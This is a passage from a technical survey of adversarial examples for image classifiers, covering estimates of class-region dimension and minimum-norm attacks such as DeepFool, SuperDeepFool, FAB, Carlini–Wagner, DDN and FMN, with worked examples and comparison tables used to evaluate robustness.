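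In the experiments, targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the difference in mean squared change shrank as resolution rose. The ratio of targeted to untargeted change is more informative, because as both values fell, the difference would shrink even if the ratio stayed constant. The ratio also fell in most cases, with exceptions mainly at the highest resolutions.

### How much of the input space a class takes up

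Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability, clipping pixels to the valid range, until the probability passes 0.9.

They estimate the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the eigenvalues λⱼ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

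(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

Ten equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 10. If one is nine times as large as each of the others, the ratio is 3.6.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the samples locally fill d dimensions evenly, a fraction 1 − μ^(−d) of them have a ratio of at most μ, so the median ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. In high dimensions, this method underestimates d unless the number of samples is enormous.

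| CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary WideResNet | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The gap was even wider on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528. For CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, the researchers sampled images that matched a description of a bedroom and images that matched a string of random letters. Both sets had a participation ratio above 135,000.

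Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a large set passes close to every image. To illustrate this, they replace the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in D-dimensional space. Its expected squared distance from a random point in the cube is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the difference between two random points has variance 1/6. The D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks therefore contribute (D − d)/6. Within its own d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers roughly the first R of that distance.

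For D = 3,072, the formula gives:

| Dimension d | R | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 or more | 509 |
| 3,072 | 1 | 468 |
| 3,072 | 19.3 | 11 |
| 3,072 | 22.7 or more | 0 |

The third row uses the radii from the paper, which are evenly spaced from 6 to 30. The paper gives a squared distance of about 50 for this case, and a direct calculation for the ellipsoid confirms it. The formula gives too low a value because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores the short radii.

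Dimension alone doesn't bring a set close, since the small ball in the second row has full dimension and is almost as far away as a 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Even a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas attacks fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network within a distance of 0.5. The model shows how a large set can be closer than a small one, but it doesn't reproduce how close real errors are.

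Calling these numbers dimensions is also misleading. A network's probability for a class varies continuously with the input, so if it is above 0.9 at a point inside the cube, it is also above 0.9 at every valid input in a small ball around that point. The set of inputs with probability above 0.9 therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not, as long as it contains a point inside the cube. The two measures describe how the samples spread out. Likewise, a participation ratio of 10 doesn't mean that natural images lie in ten dimensions, since it takes 98 directions to capture 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 as a whole.

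The sampling method also affects the spread. Uniform noise has almost the maximum participation ratio. If a tiny change to the noise makes a network confident, the samples are still nearly the original noise and keep its ratio, whatever the rest of the set looks like. The figure of 3,060 may therefore mostly show that confident inputs lie very close to random noise.

To test their explanation, Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower values on both measures. The sampled points were also farther from the starting noise when the estimated dimension was lower. The average squared distance ranged from near zero to about 600. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

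The link between dimension and distance is partly built in, because samples that barely move must keep the spread of the noise. The threshold of 0.9 also complicates the comparison, because ordinary networks often give their correct labels a probability of at least 95%, while robust ones typically give 60 to 70%. The threshold therefore selects inputs on which a robust network is unusually confident, which could by itself reduce the spread.

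Moderate robustness does not seem to require a low estimated dimension. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, yet its estimated dimension, measured by participation ratio, ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. People could recognise the samples only for a few classes of the most robust networks, such as a deer class with a ratio of 80.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that networks cannot become robust unless these sets shrink towards the dimension of natural images. The correlation is equally consistent with the reverse, that making a network robust shrinks the sets. Adversarial training makes a network respond less steeply to small changes, so noise has to change more before the network becomes confident, and the samples lose more of their original spread. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the spread directly. Doing that and then measuring robust accuracy would help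 separate cause from effect.

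## Finding the boundary by repeated linear approximation

A linear classifier's smallest adversarial perturbation has an exact formula, but measuring the distance to a neural network's decision boundary requires a search. DeepFool, the 2015 attack used for many of the measurements described so far, repeatedly approximates the network as linear and applies this formula, each time at a new point.

### DeepFool

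With two classes, the sign of a score f decides the label. At the current point xᵢ, DeepFool replaces f with its linear approximation,

f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·(x − xᵢ).

This approximation is zero on a flat surface. The next point is the foot of the perpendicular from xᵢ to that surface:

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂².

The search starts at the original input and stops as soon as the label changes. Because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the total perturbation by 2% to make sure it crosses.

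With more classes, let c be the original label. For every other class k, DeepFool computes the score difference Fₖ = fₖ − f_c at the current point and its gradient wₖ. The linear formula puts the boundary with class k at a distance of |Fₖ|/‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest such distance, takes the step

|Fₖ| wₖ / ‖wₖ‖₂²,

and then repeats the whole calculation, so the chosen class can change from one step to the next. For other norms, the dual norm replaces the l2 norm in the distance. In l-infinity, the step becomes |Fₖ|/‖wₖ‖₁ times the signs of wₖ.

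In the two-class case, this is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. With thousands of unknowns, the equation has a surface of solutions, and nothing in the method directs it to the one nearest the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe DeepFool as greedy and say it may miss the smallest perturbation.

The method's main advantage was speed, since it usually needed fewer than three steps. On the CIFAR-10 network NIN, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's length and took 1.1 seconds each to compute on a laptop. Perturbations from the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds each.

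The fast gradient sign method produced perturbations about five times as long as DeepFool's on the same network, but the comparison favored DeepFool. The researchers used the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and measured an l-infinity attack in the l2 norm. In the l-infinity norm, the fast gradient sign method's perturbations were three times as large as DeepFool's on this network.

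### Why the boundary point is not the nearest one

A two-dimensional example shows where DeepFool loses accuracy. Let the score be f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 4, so that the boundary is an ellipse. The search starts inside it at (1, 0.5), where the score is −2 and the gradient is (2, 4). DeepFool's first step is (2/20)·(2, 4) = (0.2, 0.4), which has length 0.447 and leads to (1.2, 0.9). The score is now 0.68, so the label has changed and the search stops.

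The step went too far because the score rises faster than its linear approximation. A search back along the same line finds the boundary at a distance of 0.353. The nearest boundary point is about (1.111, 0.832), at a distance of 0.350.

| Procedure | Length of the perturbation |
|---|---|
| One DeepFool step | 0.4472 |
| The same step, shortened until it ends on the boundary | 0.3527 |
| Further Newton steps until the point settles on the boundary | 0.3545 |
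| True minimum | 0.3496 |

Further Newton steps bring the point to the boundary very quickly. The second has length 0.090 and the third 0.004. But they end at a slightly worse point than the simple search back along the line, because each step moves toward the part of the boundary nearest to the current point rather than to the original input.

To find the nearest boundary point, the perturbation also needs the right direction. If the boundary is smooth, the shortest perturbation δ is parallel to the boundary's normal at the point it reaches:

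δ = λ∇f(x + δ) for some number λ.

The smallest perturbation δ is perpendicular to the boundary where it meets it. Otherwise δ would have a component along the boundary, and sliding the endpoint against that component would shorten δ. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) prove this with a Lagrange multiplier in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*. In the example, the true minimum satisfies the condition with a multiplier of λ ≈ 0.05, while DeepFool's direction is 7° away from the normal where it meets the ellipse.

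A perturbation can meet this condition without being the shortest. From the centre of the ellipse, the perturbation (2, 0) is parallel to the normal at its endpoint, but (0, 1) also reaches the boundary and is half as long. The shortest perturbation can violate the condition when pixel limits block the direct route, or when the error set has a sharp corner pointing at the input, as it can in ReLU networks.

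### SuperDeepFool

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, add a step that corrects the direction. They first run DeepFool until it finds a misclassified point y. They then compute the gradient w of the score difference at y and replace y with

x + [(y − x)·w / ‖w‖₂²] w,

where x is the original input. This keeps only the part of the perturbation that is parallel to w. If y lies exactly on the boundary, the new point is the foot of the perpendicular from the original input to the tangent plane at y.

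In the ellipse example, y is (1.2, 0.9) and w is (2.4, 7.2). The projection turns the perturbation (0.2, 0.4) into (0.14, 0.42). The new perturbation is hardly shorter, at 0.443, but its direction is almost exactly that of the smallest perturbation. SuperDeepFool ends with a search along this direction, which here gives a perturbation of length 0.3496, matching the true minimum to four decimal places.

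If the projected point has the original label again, the algorithm takes more DeepFool steps from there. Otherwise it stops. Around a bulge of the error set, the tangent plane lies on the correctly classified side, so the algorithm continues. The ellipse instead curves around the input, so the search ends after one round.

Repeating only the projection would not work, because each projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the gradient. Unless that angle tends to zero, the perturbation shrinks to nothing. The researchers therefore tried several ways of alternating DeepFool steps with projections on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool alone produced perturbations with a median length of 0.15. Alternating one DeepFool step with one projection reduced this to 0.13, and three projections after each DeepFool step gave 0.14. Running DeepFool to the boundary before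 each projection gave the shortest median length, 0.10.

The next table compares this version with DeepFool and five other attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and a loss, ALMA adjusts such weights as it runs, and DDN and FMN adjust the permitted length. FAB is explained below. Each cell gives the median l2 length, followed by the average number of gradient computations per image.

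| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet | ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 0.85 (100) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
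| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |

SuperDeepFool's perturbations are about a third as long as DeepFool's on the two ordinary networks. They are only about 0.01 shorter than those from the best of the other attacks, so SuperDeepFool's clearer advantage is that it uses few gradients. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA's median perturbation was shorter than SuperDeepFool's, at 1.26 against 1.37, but ALMA used 1,000 gradients, compared with 52 for SuperDeepFool. DeepFool's median on that network was 5.31.

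These are the developers' own comparisons. Scionis and colleagues included neither SuperDeepFool nor DeepFool in their 2026 pool of attacks.

In the ellipse example, nearly all of DeepFool's excess length came from overshooting. On real networks, errors in direction account for much more of the excess. For an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, a search back along the line reduced DeepFool's perturbations from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.09 with the same final search. The search therefore removed about 30% of DeepFool's excess over SuperDeepFool. For three adversarially trained networks, it removed between 40% and 72%.

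The measured angles also suggest that the problem is the direction of the perturbation. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine between DeepFool's perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint was 0.14, an angle of 82°. SuperDeepFool raised it to 0.72, or 44°. For the WideResNet, the cosine rose from 0.21 to 0.80. Even SuperDeepFool's perturbations are far from parallel to the gradient, which may be because the algorithm stops at the first projected point with a wrong label, without checking the angle there. The researchers proved local convergence results for the two kinds of step separately, but not for their combination.

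DeepFool's error also varies between networks, which can distort comparisons. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Pooling raised DeepFool's estimate of the median distance to the boundary from 0.40 to 0.90, but it raised SuperDeepFool's estimate only from 0.16 to 0.21. Most of the apparent gain in robustness therefore arose because DeepFool overestimated the distance by more on the network with pooling.

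### FAB: a pull back towards the original input

An earlier attack, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack or FAB, keeps searching after it has found an error. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, designed it for the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. Like DeepFool, it linearises the scores at the current point and selects the nearest of the resulting flat boundaries. It then projects two points onto that surface, the current point xᵢ and the original input x, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections:

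xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α) · projection of xᵢ + α · projection of x.

FAB gives the projection of x only a small weight because the linear approximation was made at xᵢ and may be poor elsewhere. If the approximation were accurate everywhere, the projection of x would be the ideal answer. The weight α is a/(a + b), where a and b are the distances of xᵢ and x from the flat surface. In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, FAB caps α at 0.1 and lengthens both projection steps by 5% to cross the boundary sooner.

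Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB records it if it is the closest error so far, then moves 10% of the way back towards x and continues from there. On the ellipse, the first lengthened step ends at a distance of 0.470 from x, and moving back leads to (1.189, 0.878). The projection of this point onto the new flat surface is 0.356 from x, while the projection of x itself is 0.352 away. After averaging and lengthening, FAB reaches an error at a distance of 0.354.

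The pull and the retreat gradually correct the perturbation's direction. If the boundary near the current point is flat, both projections in the l2 norm move along its normal, and neither adds to the part of the perturbation parallel to the boundary. With α = 0.1, averaging and retreating multiply this part by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in every round, so 12% of it remains after ten rounds, compared with 35% without the pull. SuperDeepFool's projection would remove all of it in one step.

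After the last round, FAB improves its best error y with three interpolation steps along the line to x. If h is the score of the wrong class minus that of the correct one, the estimated crossing point is

y − h(y)(y − x) / (h(y) − h(x)).

(The paper prints a plus sign in the denominator. Since h(x) is negative, this would usually send the search away from x.) To explore more of the boundary, FAB can also restart from random points half as far from the input as the closest error found so far.

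FAB includes the pixel limits in its projection, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards. In the earlier linear example with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the limit at zero rules out the nearest l1 boundary point, (3, −1). Clipping it gives (3, 0), where the score is still 4 and the label has not changed. FAB's exact projection reaches the boundary, and computing it takes about as long as sorting the pixels. If the flat surface does not pass through the permitted range, FAB uses the corner of the range closest to the surface.

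Croce and Hein tested these changes one at a time on an adversarially trained MNIST network. Adding only the pull towards the input improved on DeepFool, and the retreat and the restarts improved the results further. They also compared the full method, FAB, with DeepFool on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using five l2 limits for each, and found that DeepFool substantially overestimated robustness. The average robust accuracy was 56.1% with DeepFool, compared with 36.4% with FAB after ten restarts and 35.6% after 100.

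FAB also works on networks whose scores are so large that the usual loss gives no useful gradient. Multiplying all scores by 1,000 changes no labels, but it can make the network so confident that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. This scaling doesn't change FAB's steps, because they depend on the ratio of a score difference to its gradient. One CIFAR-10 defence appeared to keep 90.2% accuracy against projected gradient descent. When Croce and Hein divided its scores by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to between 2.5% and 12.9%, depending on the step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% without rescaling.

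Computing the gradient of every class score is slow when there are many classes, so Croce and Hein also offer a version of FAB that targets one rival class at a time and counts any wrong label as a success. FAB became one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, but neither it nor DeepFool is among the five best l2 attacks in *AttackBench* (2024), which sets the same limit on computation for every attack.

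### How wrong a straight line can be

DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB all return upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, with no limit on how far these exceed the true value. Brau and colleagues derived such a limit for a simpler method, which computes the gradient once, at the input, and follows the straight line it defines to the first point where the score is zero. This search gave 0.353 in the ellipse example.

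Let t be the distance along the line and d the true boundary distance. For any factor ρ between √2 and 2, there is a radius σ such that every input closer than σ to the boundary satisfies

d ≤ t ≤ ρd.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The score f has continuous derivatives of every order.
- f is positive everywhere outside some large ball, which keeps the boundary bounded.
- The gradient of f is not zero anywhere on the boundary.

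The proof bounds two sources of error. Near the boundary, the gradient at the input is within a small angle α of the normal at the nearest boundary point, and the boundary around that point stays within βd of its tangent plane. The line from the input along the gradient therefore crosses the boundary within a distance of (1 + β)d/cos α. Setting β = cos 2α reduces this to 2d cos α, so ρ is 2 cos α.

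Brau and colleagues also give a formula for a radius within which the bound must hold. Let m be the smallest length of the gradient in a neighbourhood of the boundary, and H the largest norm of the Hessian there. The neighbourhood must be narrow enough for each input in it to have a single nearest boundary point and a nonzero gradient. The guaranteed radius is the smaller of

(1 − cos α)/2 · m/H and 2 cos 2α · m/H.

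The radius is largest, at about 0.135 m/H, when α is about 43° and ρ is 1.461. The formula gives a smaller radius even for larger ρ, although a bound with a factor of 1.461 also implies one with a factor of 2.

The guarantee is very cautious even for a simple case like the ellipse. The gradient's norm on the boundary is as small as 4 and the Hessian's norm is 8, so the guaranteed radius is at most 0.067. The input (1, 0.5) is more than five times that far from the boundary, yet the straight line is only 0.9% too long.

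It is harder to use for a real network, because m and H are hard to compute over the whole neighbourhood and a ReLU network is not smooth. Brau and colleagues suggest treating a ReLU network as an approximation of a smooth function. But a smooth function that closely follows the network's creases must have large second derivatives there, which would make the radius small.

If σ were known, the theorem would also give a lower bound on an input's distance to the boundary. That distance is at least t/ρ if the input is closer than σ, and at least σ otherwise, so it is never less than the smaller of t/ρ and σ.

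In their experiments, the researchers estimated the radius from data instead. They used small networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10. As a reference for the true distance, they ran a slow penalty method with up to 10,000 steps for each of 12 penalty weights. They took the radius to be the smallest reference distance at which t exceeded 1.461 times the reference. For more than two classes, they searched along a separate line for each rival class and kept the shortest result.

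| Dataset | Average length of straight line ÷ average reference distance | Average length of DeepFool perturbation ÷ average reference distance | Estimated radius ÷ average reference distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24 | 1.29 | 0.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.78 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.22 | 1.47 | 0.26 |
| GTSRB | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.22 |

The estimated radius is less than half the average distance on every dataset, so the bound probably doesn't cover a typical image. Beyond that radius, DeepFool usually does better than the single line because it computes a new gradient at each step. The reference distances also come from an attack, so both methods may be less accurate than the table suggests.

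The researchers then ran four attacks with a budget of t/1.461 on each image. If the bound held for an image, no attack could succeed. Within the estimated radius, all four failed on MNIST and GTSRB, but on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 an attack succeeded on one image in each dataset. The estimated radius was therefore too large for these two networks. The researchers had estimated it from a random 60% of the test images, and a sample can easily miss the image for which the bound fails closest to the boundary.

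## Penalty, adaptive-norm and boundary-following attacks

DeepFool and FAB reach the boundary by solving linear approximations. Most other minimum-norm attacks use gradient descent. They cannot apply it to the predicted label directly, because the label is constant on each side of the boundary and its gradient is zero. These attacks differ mainly in what they use in place of the requirement that the label be wrong.

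### Adding a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement with a penalty. For a target label t, they minimised

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

within the pixel limits, where the loss is small if the network favours t. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from successive gradients, and repeated the search for different values of c. A large c keeps the perturbation short but may leave the label unchanged, so the best c is the largest one that still produces the target label. (The paper asks for the smallest, which would be right if c multiplied the loss.)

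Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put c on the other term and used the scores themselves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, highest score of any other class − score of class t).

The second term is zero once class t has the highest score, and then only the length matters. To keep each pixel within its limits, the attack writes it as (tanh w + 1)/2 and searches over w, which can take any value.

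Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalty terms on MNIST. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the perturbations were 25% to 30% longer than with the score margin. Losses based on probabilities are almost flat near a confidently classified image and become steep near the boundary. In one case, the slope grew from about 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹, so a penalty weight c large enough to start the search was hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end.

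Defensive distillation is a training method that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It relied on the same flatness, which it created by making the scores very large. The score margin keeps its gradient, and Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection, although the average l2 perturbation for the easiest target grew from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

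### Why choosing c is expensive

A linear example shows how large c must be. Suppose the score margin starts at m and falls by g per unit of distance, so the boundary is at distance r = m/g. After a step of length t < r along the gradient, the objective is t² + c(m − gt), which is smallest at t = cg/2. If c is below 2r/g, this point lies short of the boundary and the attack fails. For any larger c, the minimum lies on the boundary.

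The critical value 2r/g depends on the distance and the slope, which both vary between images. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536. Adversarially trained networks often needed a larger c, as the formula predicts if their boundaries are farther away and their scores change less steeply.

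A very large c does harm only because gradient descent doesn't always find the true minimum of the objective. The margin term dominates the first steps, and the descent can settle on a longer perturbation. On one MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found worse perturbations.

They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, running a complete descent for each value they try. The resulting perturbation's length was within 5% of the length at the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet images this way, using nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each.

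### Learning c during the search

An augmented Lagrangian method adjusts the weight automatically. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + μm(δ) + (ρ/2)m(δ)²,

where m(δ) is the score margin, positive while the label is still correct, and ρ is a fixed number. It then replaces μ with μ + ρm(δ), or with zero if that is negative. The weight μ grows as long as the label is correct and shrinks once the point is well past the boundary.

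Suppose the margin after a step of length t is 1.2 − t, so the boundary is at t = 1.2. With ρ = 2 and μ starting at 0, the successive minima are at 0.6, 0.9, 1.05 and 1.125, and the remaining gap halves each time. Meanwhile, μ rises through 1.2, 1.8 and 2.1 towards the critical value 2r/g = 2.4. The quadratic term lets the minima approach the boundary with a moderate ρ, so the method avoids the very large weights that disturb gradient descent.

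All four points fall short of the boundary, so an attack of this kind has to overshoot slightly to cause an error. Running a full minimisation for every μ would also be slow on a network. ALMA, an augmented Lagrangian attack, updates the weight after single gradient steps instead. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' comparison, it needed far fewer gradient computations than Carlini and Wagner's attack.

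### Adjusting the permitted length

Rony and colleagues dropped the penalty altogether. Their attack, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), keeps a current length ε and repeats three operations:

1. Add a step along the gradient of the loss to the perturbation.
2. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current point already has a wrong label, and by 1 + γ if it does not.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to the valid range.

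Each round needs one gradient. The attack starts with ε = 1 and uses γ = 0.05, so 100 reductions in a row can bring ε down to 0.0059, just small enough to find an error that requires changing a single pixel value by one grey level.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to l0, l1 and l-infinity. Their Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) follows the gradient of the score margin and treats ε as an upper limit, shortening the perturbation only when it is too long. It sets the limit as follows:

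- Before it has found any error, ε is the current perturbation's size plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
- If it has found an error but the current point has the correct label, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ.
- If the current point has a wrong label, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ, and never lets ε exceed the size of the smallest error found so far.

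The factor γ shrinks over the run, which dampens the swings across the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning the attack's settings, describes a version that starts with an infinite limit to leave the first steps unrestricted.

To compare the two rules, let the margin in one dimension be 2.64 − t − t², which puts the boundary at t = 1.2. Each gradient step has length 1. DDN uses γ = 0.05, and FMN's γ falls along a cosine curve from 0.1 to 0 over ten updates.

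| Update | DDN: perturbation | Label | FMN: limit ε | FMN: perturbation | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | correct | 2.640 | 1.000 | correct |
| 2 | 1.103 | correct | 1.213 | 1.213 | wrong |
| 3 | 1.158 | correct | 1.117 | 1.117 | correct |
| 4 | 1.216 | wrong | 1.190 | 1.190 | correct |
| 5 | 1.155 | correct | 1.250 | 1.250 | wrong |
| 6 | 1.212 | wrong | 1.206 | 1.206 | wrong |

FMN's first linear estimate is more than twice the true distance, but the step length stops the point from moving that far, and the next estimate is almost right. DDN approaches the boundary at a fixed rate. Once it gets there, each reduction followed by an increase multiplies the perturbation's length by 1 − γ² = 0.9975, so its errors move slowly closer to the boundary.

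Both attacks often end on the correctly classified side of the decision boundary, so they have to store the closest misclassified point they have found. *AttackBench* reports that many attack implementations return the last point instead.

The one-dimensional example can't show the perturbation changing direction. In an image, a step along the gradient turns the perturbation towards that gradient. A perturbation of the same length then causes misclassification by a wider margin, so the attack can shorten it. The turning stops when the perturbation and the gradient are parallel. As in the earlier ellipse example, this can happen at a boundary point that is not the nearest, and the attack may stop there.

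### What the adaptive attacks gain

Rony and colleagues compared 100 steps of DDN with the full Carlini–Wagner search on ordinary networks, using 1,000 images from each dataset:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, mean l2 length | Time | DDN, mean l2 length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 14 minutes | 1.46 | 1.5 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 30 minutes | 0.150 | 4.7 seconds |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 35 hours | 0.383 | 10 minutes |

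DDN wastes some of these steps because it always starts from a length of 1. On CIFAR-10, it takes 40 reductions to reach its median perturbation of 0.13. FMN's linear estimate avoids this delay.

On ImageNet, DeepFool's median perturbation was shorter than DDN's even after DDN had run for 1,000 steps, at 0.27 compared with 0.32. This may be because DDN rounded its images to the 256 grey levels of a real image file at every step. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread over ImageNet's pixels would average only about a sixth of a grey level, and rounding would erase most of it, so DDN had to find one concentrated on fewer pixels. DeepFool also failed on 1.5% of the images.

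DDN is fast enough for adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on its perturbations kept 67.6% accuracy against perturbations with an l2 norm of at most 0.5, compared with 56.1% for Mądry and colleagues' network. The comparison gives DDN an advantage because Mądry and colleagues trained their network against l-infinity attacks.

FMN's main advantage is that its results depend less on its settings. Pintor and colleagues tested the attacks on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network. They first took the best result for each image from 10 to 16 runs with different settings or starting points, and then used one configuration for all images. The median l1 length of FMN's perturbations rose from 2.95 to 4.18, while that of FAB's rose from 3.08 to 225.7.

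FMN did worse on a network trained for provable robustness. Its median l2 length there was 0.94 even with the best settings for each image, compared with 0.79 for DDN. The researchers suspect that flat regions and noisy gradients around the images hinder FMN's first steps.

### Following the boundary from a distant error

If gradients are unreliable near the original image x, an attack can start elsewhere. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) starts from an input that the network already labels differently, usually the closest such image in the dataset. A binary search along the line from this input to x finds a boundary point y. The attack then moves from y along the boundary towards x.

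Let h be the score margin and b its gradient at y. Each step s minimises ‖y + s − x‖ in the chosen norm, under three conditions:

- The new point y + s stays within the valid pixel range.
- It lies on the linear approximation of the boundary, so b·s = −h(y). (The paper leaves out the minus sign.)
- The step stays within a small trust region, where the linear approximation should be accurate.

Without the trust region and the pixel limits, an l2 step would go straight to the point on the tangent plane nearest to x, as SuperDeepFool's projection does. The trust region makes the attack recompute the gradient along the way.

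Each step requires solving a small optimisation problem as well as computing a gradient. Standard solvers were too slow and unstable for images, so Brendel and colleagues derived their own for each norm. Even so, Pintor and colleagues measured 61 milliseconds per query for this attack and 25 for FMN, using the l-infinity norm on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

The result also depends on the starting point. For example, suppose the boundary is the ellipse x₁² + 4x₂² = 4 and the input is (0, 0.1). A search that starts directly above the input reaches the nearest boundary point, (0, 1), at a distance of 0.9. A search that starts directly below the input stops at (0, −1), at a distance of 1.1, because every small move along the boundary from there increases the distance.

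Brendel and colleagues compared their attack with projected gradient descent at fixed l-infinity limits. Their attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network to 49.1%, compared with 60.1% for projected gradient descent. On the same group's CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks were nearly equal, at 57.0% and 57.1%. Starting far away therefore helps much more on some networks than on others.

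### Different results for the same attack

Three studies measured the median l2 perturbation for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network:

| Study | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | Brendel and colleagues' attack | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rony and colleagues | 2.11 | 1.90 | – | – |
| Brendel and colleagues | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 | – |
| Pintor and colleagues, best settings per image | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.34 | 1.23 |

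The highest value reported for Carlini and Wagner's attack is twice the lowest. One likely reason is that Rony and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps for each c, while Pintor and colleagues allowed only 250. Pintor and colleagues found FMN better than Brendel and colleagues' attack, but neither median they reported matches the 1.15 that Brendel and colleagues had already reported. Differences this large between studies make it hard to rank attacks whose results are close.

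An evaluator can also run several attacks and keep the shortest perturbation found for each image. Scionis and colleagues choose such a combination under a limit on the total number of forward and backward passes. Their algorithm repeatedly gives more passes to the attack that most improves the combined robustness curve per extra pass. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 passes, because further steps rarely shorten the best perturbation. The method combines existing attacks, so it can find only errors that at least one of them finds.

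### Norms that gradient descent handles badly

The l-infinity norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because its gradient acts only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, gradient descent can alternate between reducing one and the other without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ and lower τ by 10% whenever all changes are below it.

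The l0 norm, the number of changed pixels, has no useful gradient because slightly adjusting a pixel that has already changed doesn't affect it. Finding the smallest l0 solution is also NP-hard. Carlini and Wagner run their l2 attack, restore the pixel that contributes least to the error, forbid further changes to it, and repeat until the attack fails. The remaining set of pixels may not be the smallest possible. FMN keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

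Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth function:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, one of 0.03 as 0.47 and one of 0.01 as 0.09. The slope is largest at a change of about 0.018, where it is nearly 300 times the slope at 0.3. Gradient descent therefore pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones.

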